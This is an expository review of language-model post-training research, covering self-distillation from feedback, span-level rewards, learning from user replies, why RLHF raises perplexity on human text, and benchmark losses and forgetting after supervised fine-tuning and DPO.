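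On LiveCodeBench, SDPO led GRPO by only 1.7 points here, compared with 7.6 points in the original paper with the same model, mostly because GRPO scored higher here. VPD led SDPO by 2.3 points, or three of the 131 problems. The science results are better evidence that training the teacher helps, since VPD had the highest average for all three models.

Self-distillation failed in two harder tests. One was a cold start, in which training began from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. SDPO's accuracy fell to nearly zero. VPD delayed the collapse but still did worse than GRPO. Li and colleagues suspect that a base model can't use feedback in its prompt well, so the teacher's probabilities are poor targets from the start.

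The other was mathematics, where Qwen3-8B was trained on a set of hard problems. SDPO collapsed again and VPD delayed the collapse, while GRPO reached 83.8% on MATH500. The researchers say this is because imprecise feedback makes the student copy flawed intermediate steps, whereas GRPO lets it try any approach and rewards only a correct result.

Song and colleagues did improve on GRPO in mathematics, but with a weaker student and a much larger critic. They also checked each revised answer before deciding whether to make it more or less likely. SDPO's loss has no such check, so nothing corrects the student when the teacher is wrong. The missing check may explain the conflicting results, though no experiment has tested its effect separately.

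### Turning comments into rewards for spans

An older approach converts each comment into numerical rewards for parts of the answer. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a critique of an answer, then list which phrases were good or poor according to the critique. Each token in a good phrase gets +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and all others get 0. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce such critiques and lists, and used the resulting rewards in PPO with a KL penalty.

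The method beat PPO with a single reward on all four programming benchmarks, averaging 66.1% compared with 62.5% for PPO and 62.3% for ILF. When GPT-4o listed phrases without writing a critique first, the average fell to 59.2%, below the untrained model's 61.1%. Writing the critique evidently helps GPT-4o find the right phrases, even though the training uses only the numbers.

The rewards were quite noisy. On general questions, only 46% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor were poor according to GPT-4o, and the reward model found just 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o considered poor. Rewards for spans also don't show what should replace a bad phrase. In the averaging example, they could penalise `return`, but they couldn't raise the probability of `if` as the teacher in SDPO does. They don't require the student to understand the feedback, though, so they might suit weaker models.

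### What carries over to human comments?

Programs and models provided the feedback in all the tests above. Unlike an error message, which is accurate and concerns the answer itself, feedback from people can be mistaken, off topic or specific to what one person wants.

Wang and colleagues used human comments in one test, taking them from Scheurer and colleagues' summarisation dataset of 5,000 Reddit posts. Training on these comments gave a score of 0.286 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written summaries, compared with 0.291 for GPT-4o's critiques and 0.262 for ordinary PPO. Human comments therefore gave most of the improvement over PPO that GPT-4o's critiques did, at least for short summaries and paid annotators.

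Ordinary users also react to answers during a conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied SDPO to these reactions. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model adds a few words after "YES", and the user complains. With the complaint in its prompt, the model gives the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them.

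One experiment used about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a selection in which users had shown dissatisfaction or asked for changes. The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the models being trained were learning from users' replies to other models' answers. Even so, on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges answers to general requests, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% and Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers in the same conversations cut Qwen3-4B's score to 18.9%, so the gains must come from the users' reactions rather than the answers.

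User replies that were unrelated to the model's answer did little harm. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval when trained on randomly chosen conversations instead of the selected ones, but only to 50.7%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained models to suit individual users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original more than 85% of the time. But another model both played the user and judged the answers, so this result is weak evidence of how well the training would work with real people.

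A relevant reply can still be bad guidance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter removed about half of users' comments as too personal to learn from, and SDPO has no such filter. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO also can't tell a fair correction from an attempt to push the model into misleading or unsafe answers. Programmers can catch bad feedback by running the code, but there is no comparable test for most conversations.

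### Effects on other abilities

Two of these papers tested Qwen3-8B on the same three benchmarks after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact format instructions. ArenaHard uses a model to judge answers to difficult requests and, separately, to creative writing tasks. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | IFEval | ArenaHard, difficult requests | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
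|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| GRPO on code | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 |
| SDPO on code | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct code answers | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 |
| SDPO on selected user replies | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| SDPO on random user replies | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* presents SDPO as avoiding catastrophic forgetting. The losses are far from catastrophic, but the model's creative writing score fell by about a fifth after training on code. Models trained with SDPO lost slightly less than those trained with GRPO, and both lost less than models fine-tuned on the teacher's answers. This fits other evidence that models forget less when they learn from their own output.

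The training data seems to have mattered more than the choice between SDPO and GRPO. SDPO lowered the creative writing score to 11.1 when the model trained on code and raised it to 16.2 when it trained on selected user replies, presumably because ordinary conversations have more in common with creative writing than contest problems do. But the gains don't extend to every model. Qwen3-4B, which improved a lot on AlpacaEval, fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on ArenaHard's difficult requests after training on the same replies.

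## Does preference training make a model worse at predicting text?

It usually does. The aligned versions of open models tend to have clearly higher perplexity on ordinary text than their base models. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), Tjuatja and Neubig found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, had a perplexity of 9.9 per word on a mix of web pages, books, code and papers, while its chat version had 13.9. Part of this loss follows from the mathematics of RLHF, which also shows when preference training could improve prediction.

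### What the RLHF optimum implies

At the RLHF optimum, an answer has probability π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's own answers. The negative log-probability of a human-written answer y therefore changes by ln Z(x) − r(x,y)/β. Averaging over human text gives the change in cross-entropy:

ln E_ref[exp(r/β)] − E_human[r]/β

E_ref is the average over the reference model's answers, and E_human is the average over what people write.

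If the reference is a base model that already matches human text exactly, both averages are over the same distribution. Because the exponential function is convex, the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) is at least as large as the average of r/β (Jensen's inequality). The change therefore can't be negative, and it is zero only if every answer earns the same reward. We should expect this, since no model can predict text better than one that has the true probabilities, but the formula also gives the size of the loss.

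Here is a made-up case with three possible continuations of a text.

| | Human text and base model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation with reward 0 | 50% | 18% | 4% |
| Continuation with reward 1 | 30% | 29% | 16% |
| Continuation with reward 2 | 20% | 53% | 80% |
| Perplexity on human text | 2.80 | 3.88 | 9.42 |
| Perplexity on the model's own text | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.81 |

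At β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.2 × 7.39 = 2.79, and its logarithm is 1.03. The average reward of human text is 0.7, so cross-entropy rises by 0.33 and perplexity by a factor of 1.39. At β = 0.5, most of the increase in cross-entropy comes from the first continuation, which people write half the time but to which the model now assigns a probability of only 4%. The model's own text is easier for it to predict than before.

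Real rewards apply to whole answers, so the increase in cross-entropy is spread over many tokens. If the cross-entropy of a 200-token answer rises by 20 nats, the average increase is 0.1 nats per token, which raises per-token perplexity by about 11%.

Real base models don't match human text exactly, so the change can be negative. This happens when E_human[r]/β exceeds ln E_ref[exp(r/β)], which requires human text to earn more reward on average than the base model's samples. Suppose the base model in the example stays the same, but people write the three continuations 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. Perplexity on human text starts at 3.69 and falls to 2.81 at β = 1, because training has moved the model towards what people write. At β = 0.5 it rises to 3.73, because the model has moved too far in that direction.

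The turning point comes when the model's average reward equals that of human text, because the derivative of the formula with respect to 1/β is the difference between the two. In this example, human text averages 1.3, while the model averages 0.7 at the start, 1.35 at β = 1 and 1.76 at β = 0.5. Developers often train past this point because they want answers that people like at least as much as human ones. Beyond it, further gains in reward make human text harder to predict, although the model may still predict it better than the base model did.

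The KL penalty gives limited protection against worse text prediction because it averages over the model's own answers, while perplexity averages over human text. Suppose two continuations are equally likely, both in human text and under the reference model, and training cuts the probability of one to one in a million. The KL divergence in the penalty rises to only 0.69 nats, because the model almost never writes that continuation, but perplexity on human text rises from 2 to 1,000.

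The formula leaves out the effect of supervised fine-tuning on prediction, because the reference model is normally the SFT model. It also covers only the prompts used in training. An encyclopedia article isn't an answer to any of those prompts, so the effect on how well the model predicts it depends on how the change in the model's parameters generalises.

Research on forgetting suggests that how much a fine-tuned model forgets is loosely linked to how far it has moved from the base model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that forgetting of earlier tasks depended on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models, measured on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between forgetting and KL divergence across models, methods and datasets, which would explain about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. Both papers measured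 forgetting by task performance, so the link between KL divergence and perplexity may be different.

### A test on nine collections of text

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested prediction directly by comparing Llama 2 with two aligned versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and the open model OLMo with its aligned version. They call base models "world models" because they predict whatever text might come next, and aligned models "agent models" because they act towards a goal.

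The test text came from nine collections. Three were typical pretraining material (Wikipedia, general web pages and scientific papers), and two contained news stories and scientific papers that appeared after the models were developed. One was a set of instructions with answers, and three were conversations with assistants, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

The aligned models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models, even on the instructions and conversations. The higher perplexity on web pages didn't surprise Li and colleagues, since nobody had trained the aligned models to keep predicting web pages. The result on conversations is more interesting because these models are meant for conversation.

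The formula suggests that an aligned model can be good at conversation but predict other people's conversations poorly, because it concentrates its probability on replies that would score well. A collection of conversations also includes ordinary people's messages and replies of mixed quality.

Tjuatja and Neubig show how large the loss can be by measuring perplexity per word on documents from six parts of Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text.

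| Family | Base, 7B | Aligned, 7B | Base, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9.86 | 13.91 | 8.77 |
| OLMo 2 | 9.80 | 12.76 | 8.76 |

Alignment raised cross-entropy by 0.34 per word for Llama 2 and 0.26 for OLMo 2. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered it by about 0.12 and 0.11, so the increase from alignment was two to three times as large as the decrease from adding parameters. Tjuatja and Neubig also searched for groups of words in similar contexts that one model predicted better than the other. The aligned models still did better on some groups related to dialogue.

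### Is it only overconfidence?

A model could have high perplexity simply because its probabilities are too extreme, even if it ranks the possible next tokens correctly. To test this, Li and colleagues used the Shannon Game, which ignores probabilities and counts how many wrong guesses a model ranks above the right one. They tested Llama 2 on predicting the last word of passages from Lambada.

| Llama 2 model | Exactly right | Average number of wrong guesses |
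|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7B, chat | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B, chat | 66.5% | 8.6 |

Both chat models ranked the candidates worse than their base models did, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. But the larger chat model got the word exactly right almost as often as its base model. Lambada is also only one narrow test, and Askell and colleagues found that trivial formatting changes could shift its scores substantially.

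A model's ranking can get worse without the model losing knowledge. In the three-continuation example, the model's first choice at β = 1 is the continuation that people write least often. The model computes this ranking from the original probabilities and the rewards, so someone who knew the rewards could recover the original ranking exactly.

### Does further training restore prediction?

Li and colleagues continued next-token training of both the base models and the aligned models on text from each of the nine collections. Afterwards, the aligned models still had higher perplexity than the base models, including on instructions and conversations. If alignment only changed the surface of a model, a little of this training should have restored its predictions.

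They concluded that recovering the ability is at least not trivial, but left open whether the information is still in the model. Giving the base and aligned models the same extra training favours the base model, which starts ahead, and an aligned model that is still behind after a short run might catch up in a longer one. It would be more informative to measure how much training an aligned model needs to reach the base model's original perplexity.

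Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, ran what amounts to a bigger version of this test on newer models. To get a model that writes like a user rather than an assistant, they trained Llama 3 models to predict people's messages to ChatGPT, using over a million examples from about 344,000 conversations. They trained both the base and instruction-tuned versions, each at 1 and 8 billion parameters.

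Starting training from the base model rather than the instruction-tuned version gave lower perplexity on users' messages from a separate dataset, at both model sizes. It also produced more natural text. An AI-writing detector scored the 8-billion-parameter model's text at 80.2 for human likeness when training started from the base model, and at 56.5 when it started from the instruction-tuned version. Real users' text scored 90.2. The effects of assistant training can evidently persist through a million examples of a different task.

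*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) offers some evidence that a model may retain information it no longer uses properly. Laubrock asked six base models and their aligned versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states. The probes distinguished the texts well, but the models' own answers didn't, and alignment made those answers worse on average.

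Alignment had the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether statements with and without "not" were true. Probes could detect almost perfectly from every model whether a statement was true, yet several base models answered badly until alignment training corrected this. In both cases alignment mainly changed how the model turned information into an answer. But in both tasks the model judges a text it has just read, and predicting the next word of an arbitrary document may depend on different parts of the model.

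### Confident predictions and repeated passages

In the made-up example, the model's perplexity on its own text falls as the reward gets more weight. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. When an aligned model continued its own text, its most probable next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well below 0.7, whether they continued human text or their own.

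The aligned models were less certain when predicting human text than when predicting their own. Compared with base models, they gave a non-negligible probability (more than one in 100 million) to slightly more tokens on human text, but to far fewer on their own text. An aligned model therefore seems to stick to familiar kinds of text when it writes, while human text takes it outside them.

Li and colleagues generated 100 answers to each of 80 prompts to see what makes this text so predictable. They compared aligned and base models using nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value. They set this value to 0.9 for aligned models and 0.7 for base models so that both would produce a similar variety of short phrases overall. The match was close but not exact. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 48.5% of four-token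 sequences were unique in the base model's answers and 44.2% in the chat model's.

The aligned models still repeated long passages across answers much more. For an average prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the answers, and a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, about a sentence.

The researchers then aligned the 100 answers to each prompt using software that biologists use to compare protein and DNA sequences. They looked for anchor spans, passages of at least 30 characters that occur at the same place in at least 20% of the answers. When Llama 2 Chat answered a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all its answers followed the same sequence of anchor spans, with varying text in between. The base model showed no such structure in the examples that Li and colleagues plotted.

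The researchers interpret the anchor spans as an implicit blueprint for the answer. To support this, they trained linear probes on the internal states of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict tokens one to three places beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate for the aligned model on its own text. This might mean that the model plans ahead, but the researchers acknowledge that more repetitive text is easier to predict anyway. Shared passages alone don't show planning either, since a model could produce them one token at a time by always choosing the most likely continuation.

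### Results on newer models

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models, including two sizes of Qwen3 (2025), with their instruction-tuned versions. The models had to predict what a person would write next in a conversation. The instruction-tuned models had very low perplexity on their own text and markedly higher perplexity on human text, while the base models had nearly equal perplexity on both.

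A model with the true probabilities would give human text and its own samples equal perplexity, because both would come from the same distribution. But equal perplexity doesn't prove that a model predicts well, because a model that gave every token the same probability would also achieve it. Kang and colleagues therefore also compared the two sets of text as a whole, using MAUVE, a measure that is 1 when samples are statistically indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit threads and on two collections of chatbot conversations, and instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower.

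In one of their examples, a person planning a trip has a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating, and the assistant opens by asking how they are. The real person and the base model both replied that they were fine, but the instruction-tuned model made the mistake of immediately asking for places with outdoor seating. In this planning task, instruction-tuned models averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people.

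Naous and colleagues, however, found that before any further training, instruction-tuned models predicted users' messages better than base models did. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 98.3 as a base model and 26.2 as an instruction-tuned one. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the figures were 37.7 and 26.1.

This comparison may have been unfair to the base models, because Naous and colleagues chose the prompt for the instruction-tuned models by how well it lowered perplexity on similar data. The larger base model also did much worse than the small one, which is odd because larger models normally predict text better. The prompt format may have been unfamiliar to the larger model. At the least, the result shows that instructions about how users write can make a large difference to an aligned model's predictions.

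Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, controlled for format more carefully, though they predicted people's choices rather than their text. They compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. They took each prediction from the probabilities the model gave to tokens such as "accept" and "reject". The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Base models also predicted better about five times as often as aligned ones, whether both received the same plain text or both received the aligned model's chat format.

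In one-shot games the result was reversed, and aligned models won about four times as many comparisons as base models. On choices between lotteries, they won about twice as many. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the difference between what people do and what they approve of. In a simple choice, people mostly act as theory recommends. Over several rounds they also retaliate and bluff, which aligned models underpredict. This resembles the two cases of the formula, where favouring well-rewarded text improves prediction if people write that way and harms it if they don't.

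These tests cover only models whose developers have released a base version for comparison. The largest model Kang and colleagues tested had 24 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to the leading models of 2026.

### Demonstrations or preferences?

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to RLHF, but they compared base models with aligned models that had gone through both supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and preference training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also covered only two families of base models. The researchers say that repeating all the training with different random seeds would be useful but too expensive.

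Other results suggest that supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations has a large effect. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) gives the perplexity of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on its own answers to prompts from a toxicity test. It was 7.10 for the base model and 6.32 after supervised fine-tuning. Further training lowered it to 6.25 with PPO or 6.15 with DPO, so supervised fine-tuning accounts for more than four fifths of the total fall in either case. But a fall in perplexity on the model's own text needn't come with an equal rise on human text.

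*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how concentrated a model's probabilities were for the first token of its answer at each stage of the larger Tülu 3 recipe, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They became more concentrated after supervised fine-tuning, again after DPO, and again after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Laubrock had a checkpoint from each stage for two models, and in both, the change in judgements of authorship happened during supervised fine-tuning.

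Preference data therefore probably causes only part of the rise in perplexity, and perhaps a small part. A direct test would measure perplexity on the same human text after each stage, with several training runs per stage.

### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Li and colleagues argue that some loss is unavoidable, even with better training methods. Their argument starts from the difficulty of writing a long answer. A base model samples each token from a wide range of possibilities, and one bad token can lead it astray. If the chance of a serious error is e per token and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in ℓ tokens is

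1 − (1 − e)^ℓ

With e at 0.1% and an answer of 500 tokens, this is already 39%.

Li and colleagues then point out that an agent that can choose its next state does at least as well as one whose next state is random, because the best of several outcomes is never worse than their average. Planning would be pointless if the next state were completely random. A model that has to write well over hundreds of tokens should therefore make its own text less random, for example by returning to passages that have worked before, while a model that predicts other people's text has to preserve the randomness in that text. They conclude that a model with fixed capacity can't be the best at both.

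The two tasks conflict when they use the same prompt, because a model has only one distribution over continuations of a given text, and the formula shows how favouring high rewards changes it. But the prompts usually differ. An assistant's turn in a chat is surrounded by special formatting that web pages lack, and a model could in principle use this formatting to tell which task it has. The planning argument applies to text the model writes as an assistant, and gives no reason for the model to become more certain about the next word of somebody else's web page.

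Fixed capacity is then the only reason the trade-off is necessary. Any real model has a limited number of parameters, so the assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that the loss is large. If capacity were the main problem, larger models should lose less. In the Shannon Game, the loss in exactly right answers did shrink, from 11.7 points at 7 billion parameters to 1.1 points at 70 billion, but the number of extra wrong guesses barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.5. Shapira and colleagues found that the base models' advantage in multi-round games grew with size, the opposite of what we would expect if limited capacity were the cause.

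A simpler explanation is that the usual preference objectives don't reward a model for predicting ordinary text. The InstructGPT team added a term that does, by mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the gap persists when developers train a model for both goals throughout, which would test their claim more directly.

Even if one model can't do both jobs perfectly, a system of two models can come close. Li and colleagues suggest one that calls on a world model or an agent model as needed. Kang and colleagues built a similar system to simulate people in conversation. A base model writes several possible messages, and an instruction-tuned model picks one but can't edit it. By the MAUVE metric, the chosen messages were about as close to human text as those of a base model alone. In a booking task, the pair's sequences of conversational moves,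 such as requests and replies, were closer to people's than those of any single model in the comparison.

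## Do aligned models do worse at other tasks, and which training is responsible?

Aligned models do worse than their base models at some tasks and better at others, so their average score across many tasks often changes little. Early studies found large losses in reading comprehension and translation after reinforcement learning. The most detailed recent comparison finds that supervised fine-tuning causes larger losses than preference training. Some of the losses disappear when researchers change the prompt, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the model has lost an ability.

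### What InstructGPT lost at each stage

The InstructGPT team tested GPT-3 and the models trained from it on public benchmarks. The table gives zero-shot results (with no worked examples in the prompt) for the 175-billion-parameter models. The last column gives results for reinforcement learning without the pretraining text that the team added to the released training recipe.

| Test | Task | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO |
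|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Answer from a passage, or say that it has no answer | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 |
| DROP | Count or compare facts in a passage | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| QuAC | Answer follow-up questions on a passage | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 |
| WMT 2015 | Translate French into English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| RTE | Judge whether a conclusion follows | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 |
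| SST | Tell praise from criticism | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 |

The training stage that lowered scores the most differs by test and by model size. Most of the loss on DROP came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation came with PPO. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, however, the SQuADv2 score fell from 52.0 to 36.9 after SFT and was 45.4 after PPO.

These columns separate the stages only roughly, because PPO didn't start from the SFT model in the table. Ouyang and colleagues trained that model for 16 passes through the demonstrations, but they started PPO from another model, trained for only two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. If this lighter fine-tuning did less harm, PPO caused more of the losses than the table suggests.

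The four tests where scores fell most all compare the model's wording with a reference answer. SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC use the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". If a model writes "People aged 25 to 44 came second", three of its seven words match, so the shares are 3/7 and 1, and this correct answer scores 60%. On the three tests where the model picks from a few options, PPO lost at most 4 points and gained up to 14.

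A more talkative style can therefore explain part of the loss, though nobody has measured how much. The tests also cover little of what OpenAI's customers wanted, since classification and question answering made up about 18% of their prompts, and open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This helps explain how people could strongly prefer a model that had lost 20 points on SQuADv2.

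### Do larger models lose less?

Anthropic's first large RLHF study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on a range of benchmarks. But the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF on zero-shot tests, and about as well as before when the prompt included examples.

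InstructGPT doesn't fit this pattern, since the 175-billion-parameter model lost more on SQuADv2 and translation than the smaller models did. The two teams used different base models, training data and benchmarks, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

The amount of training matters too. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked one model's scores as its reward rose. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open base model, on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Then they raised its reward on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data by rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer that a reward model scored highest.

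As the reward rose, scores for French-to-English translation and reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) kept falling, while common-sense scores rose and then fell. Lin and colleagues measured these losses against the instruction-tuned model, so the reward stage must have caused them. But that stage used rejection sampling, which trains with the ordinary next-token loss on chosen answers, so the experiment can't show that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO cause such losses.

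The format of the tests may also matter. Lin and colleagues' common-sense group consists of multiple-choice tests, including RACE, a set of English reading exams. The scores that fell from the start were again those on tests that grade the model's own wording.

Because the common-sense scores rise and then fall, a single measurement can show a gain or a loss depending on when training stops. Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long as usual, with pretraining text mixed in. The model beat GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 early in training but scored slightly below it by the end.

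### What the table for chain of hindsight supports

Liu and colleagues compared GPT-J with two models trained from it, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by chain of hindsight. They ran 22 tests, giving the models no examples, one example or several.

| Average score | GPT-J | Supervised fine-tuning | Chain of hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 40.60 | 40.54 | 40.95 |
| One example | 42.53 | 42.53 | 43.14 |
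| Several examples | 39.38 | 39.59 | 39.98 |

In "Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback", supervised fine-tuning lowered GPT-J's average performance by only 0.06 points when the prompt contained no examples, and raised it by 0.21 points when the prompt contained several. The paper nonetheless attributes the fall to the alignment tax and concludes that chain of hindsight is less susceptible to it.

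When the prompt contains no examples, most of chain of hindsight's gain comes from one test. The net gain over the 22 tests is 7.8 points, and 6.3 of those come from WSC, in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. The average gain on the other 21 tests is 0.07 points. Of the 22 scores, ten went up, eleven went down and one stayed the same.

WSC results are weak evidence here. The version the InstructGPT team used has 104 questions with two answers each, so if Liu and colleagues used the same set, a difference of 6.3 points is six or seven questions. GPT-J scored 36.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that scores this low probably favours one of the two answers regardless of the question, and training may simply have weakened that bias.

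The comparison has other problems. The researchers copied GPT-J's scores from an earlier paper and ran only the two trained models themselves, so small differences in setup could produce differences of this size. The scores on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, are all below 6, although the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gets 68% right. This suggests that something other than the models' ability limited at least some of the results.

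More importantly, both trained models were protected against forgetting, because each training step mixed 2,048 pieces of pretraining text with 512 examples of human feedback. The table therefore can't show what supervised fine-tuning or chain of hindsight does without that protection, and it doesn't include RLHF. It shows at most that, with plenty of pretraining text mixed in, both methods left GPT-J's average score almost unchanged.

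### Counting lost and gained questions separately

A model can forget a lot while its average score barely changes. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before alignment and 62 afterwards. It may have kept all 60 and learned two more, or it may now get 12 of them wrong and 14 others right, which matters to anyone who needs those 12 answers. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts lost and gained questions separately for almost 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 benchmarks.

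Lucky guesses complicate the count. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question may be right before training and wrong after it without having forgotten anything. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions would produce an apparent loss on 25% of them. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If its accuracy is a before training and a′ afterwards, the share of questions lost by chance is

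(1 − a)/(k − 1) · (1 − a′)

The first factor is the share of questions the model got right by luck, and the second is its error rate after training. The formula for gains by chance gives the same number. In the example with 60 and 62 correct answers, if each question has four options, the product is 0.4/3 × 0.38, or about 5.1%. Subtracting this from both the losses and the gains leaves 6.9% lost and 8.9% gained.

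The table shows the corrected figures for the base version and the developer's own instruction-tuned version of two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Questions | Llama 3.1: lost | Llama 3.1: gained | Qwen2.5: lost | Qwen2.5: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% | 16.5% | 5.2% |
| Knowledge | 20.6% | 10.8% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Logic | 10.9% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 14.6% |
| Science and technology | 5.9% | 15.1% | 5.4% | 11.9% |
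| Mathematics | 7.3% | 19.3% | 4.2% | 19.0% |
| All groups | 10.8% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 11.0% |

After alignment, Llama lost about one in five of its earlier correct answers, even though its overall accuracy, corrected for guessing, barely changed, going from 54.5% to 55.1%. Larger models lost somewhat less. For Qwen2.5, the share of lost questions was 8.5% with 3 billion parameters and 6.7% with 32 billion.

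The group names are broader than the tests they cover. "Culture", for example, consists of two tasks, judging whether statements about sport are plausible and recommending films. The base models' prompts also included worked examples to teach the answer format, while the instruction-tuned models' prompts didn't. These examples may have shown the base models what the tasks require, which would exaggerate the instruction-tuned models' drop in performance.

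The correction also doesn't account for the randomness Harmon and colleagues used when sampling the models' answers. A model that is unsure of an answer may get it right in one run and wrong in the next. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that seems to have barely changed in its last round of training, lost 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%. Noise of this size wouldn't affect the results for Llama much, but a weaker model probably has more noise because it is unsure of more answers.

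This study can't show which stage of alignment is responsible, because it treats everything between the base model and the developer's instruction-tuned version as one step. For training on step-by-step reasoning, Harmon and colleagues grouped supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning because the two had similar effects. The coverage of the training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on a broad mix of problems lost a low to moderate share of questions, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 17.7% after training on programming problems.

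### CapTrack: supervised fine-tuning does more harm than DPO

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The researchers took seven instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them further for legal or medical work. Some models had supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples, some had DPO on 126,000 preference pairs, and some had both, one after the other. About half the data in each mixture was general, and the rest was legal or medical.

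The researchers then used 28 benchmarks to look for losses outside the new field. They sorted abilities into three groups, named CAN, WILL and HOW.

| Group | What it covers | Examples | A large fall after fine-tuning on legal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | What a model can do with a good prompt | Knowledge, reasoning, other languages | Llama, other languages: −29.4% |
| WILL | What it does by default | Refusals, completeness, length | Gemma, attempting underspecified tasks: −54.9% |
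| HOW | How reliably it carries out instructions | Output format, tool use, long conversations | Llama, consistency over several turns: −16.6% |

On average, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 12.66% and DPO lowered them by 2.43%, relative to the model's score before the extra training. A fall from 50% to 45% therefore counts as a 10% drop. When Thede and colleagues repeated the DPO runs under matched conditions to rule out the difference in data as the cause, the average drop was 2.71%.

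Standard tests would have missed much of the loss. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but lost 16.4% on tasks in other languages. Larger models didn't consistently lose less than smaller ones. Replacing the legal data with general data from the Tülu 3 recipe didn't consistently reduce the losses, so specialisation can't be the main cause.

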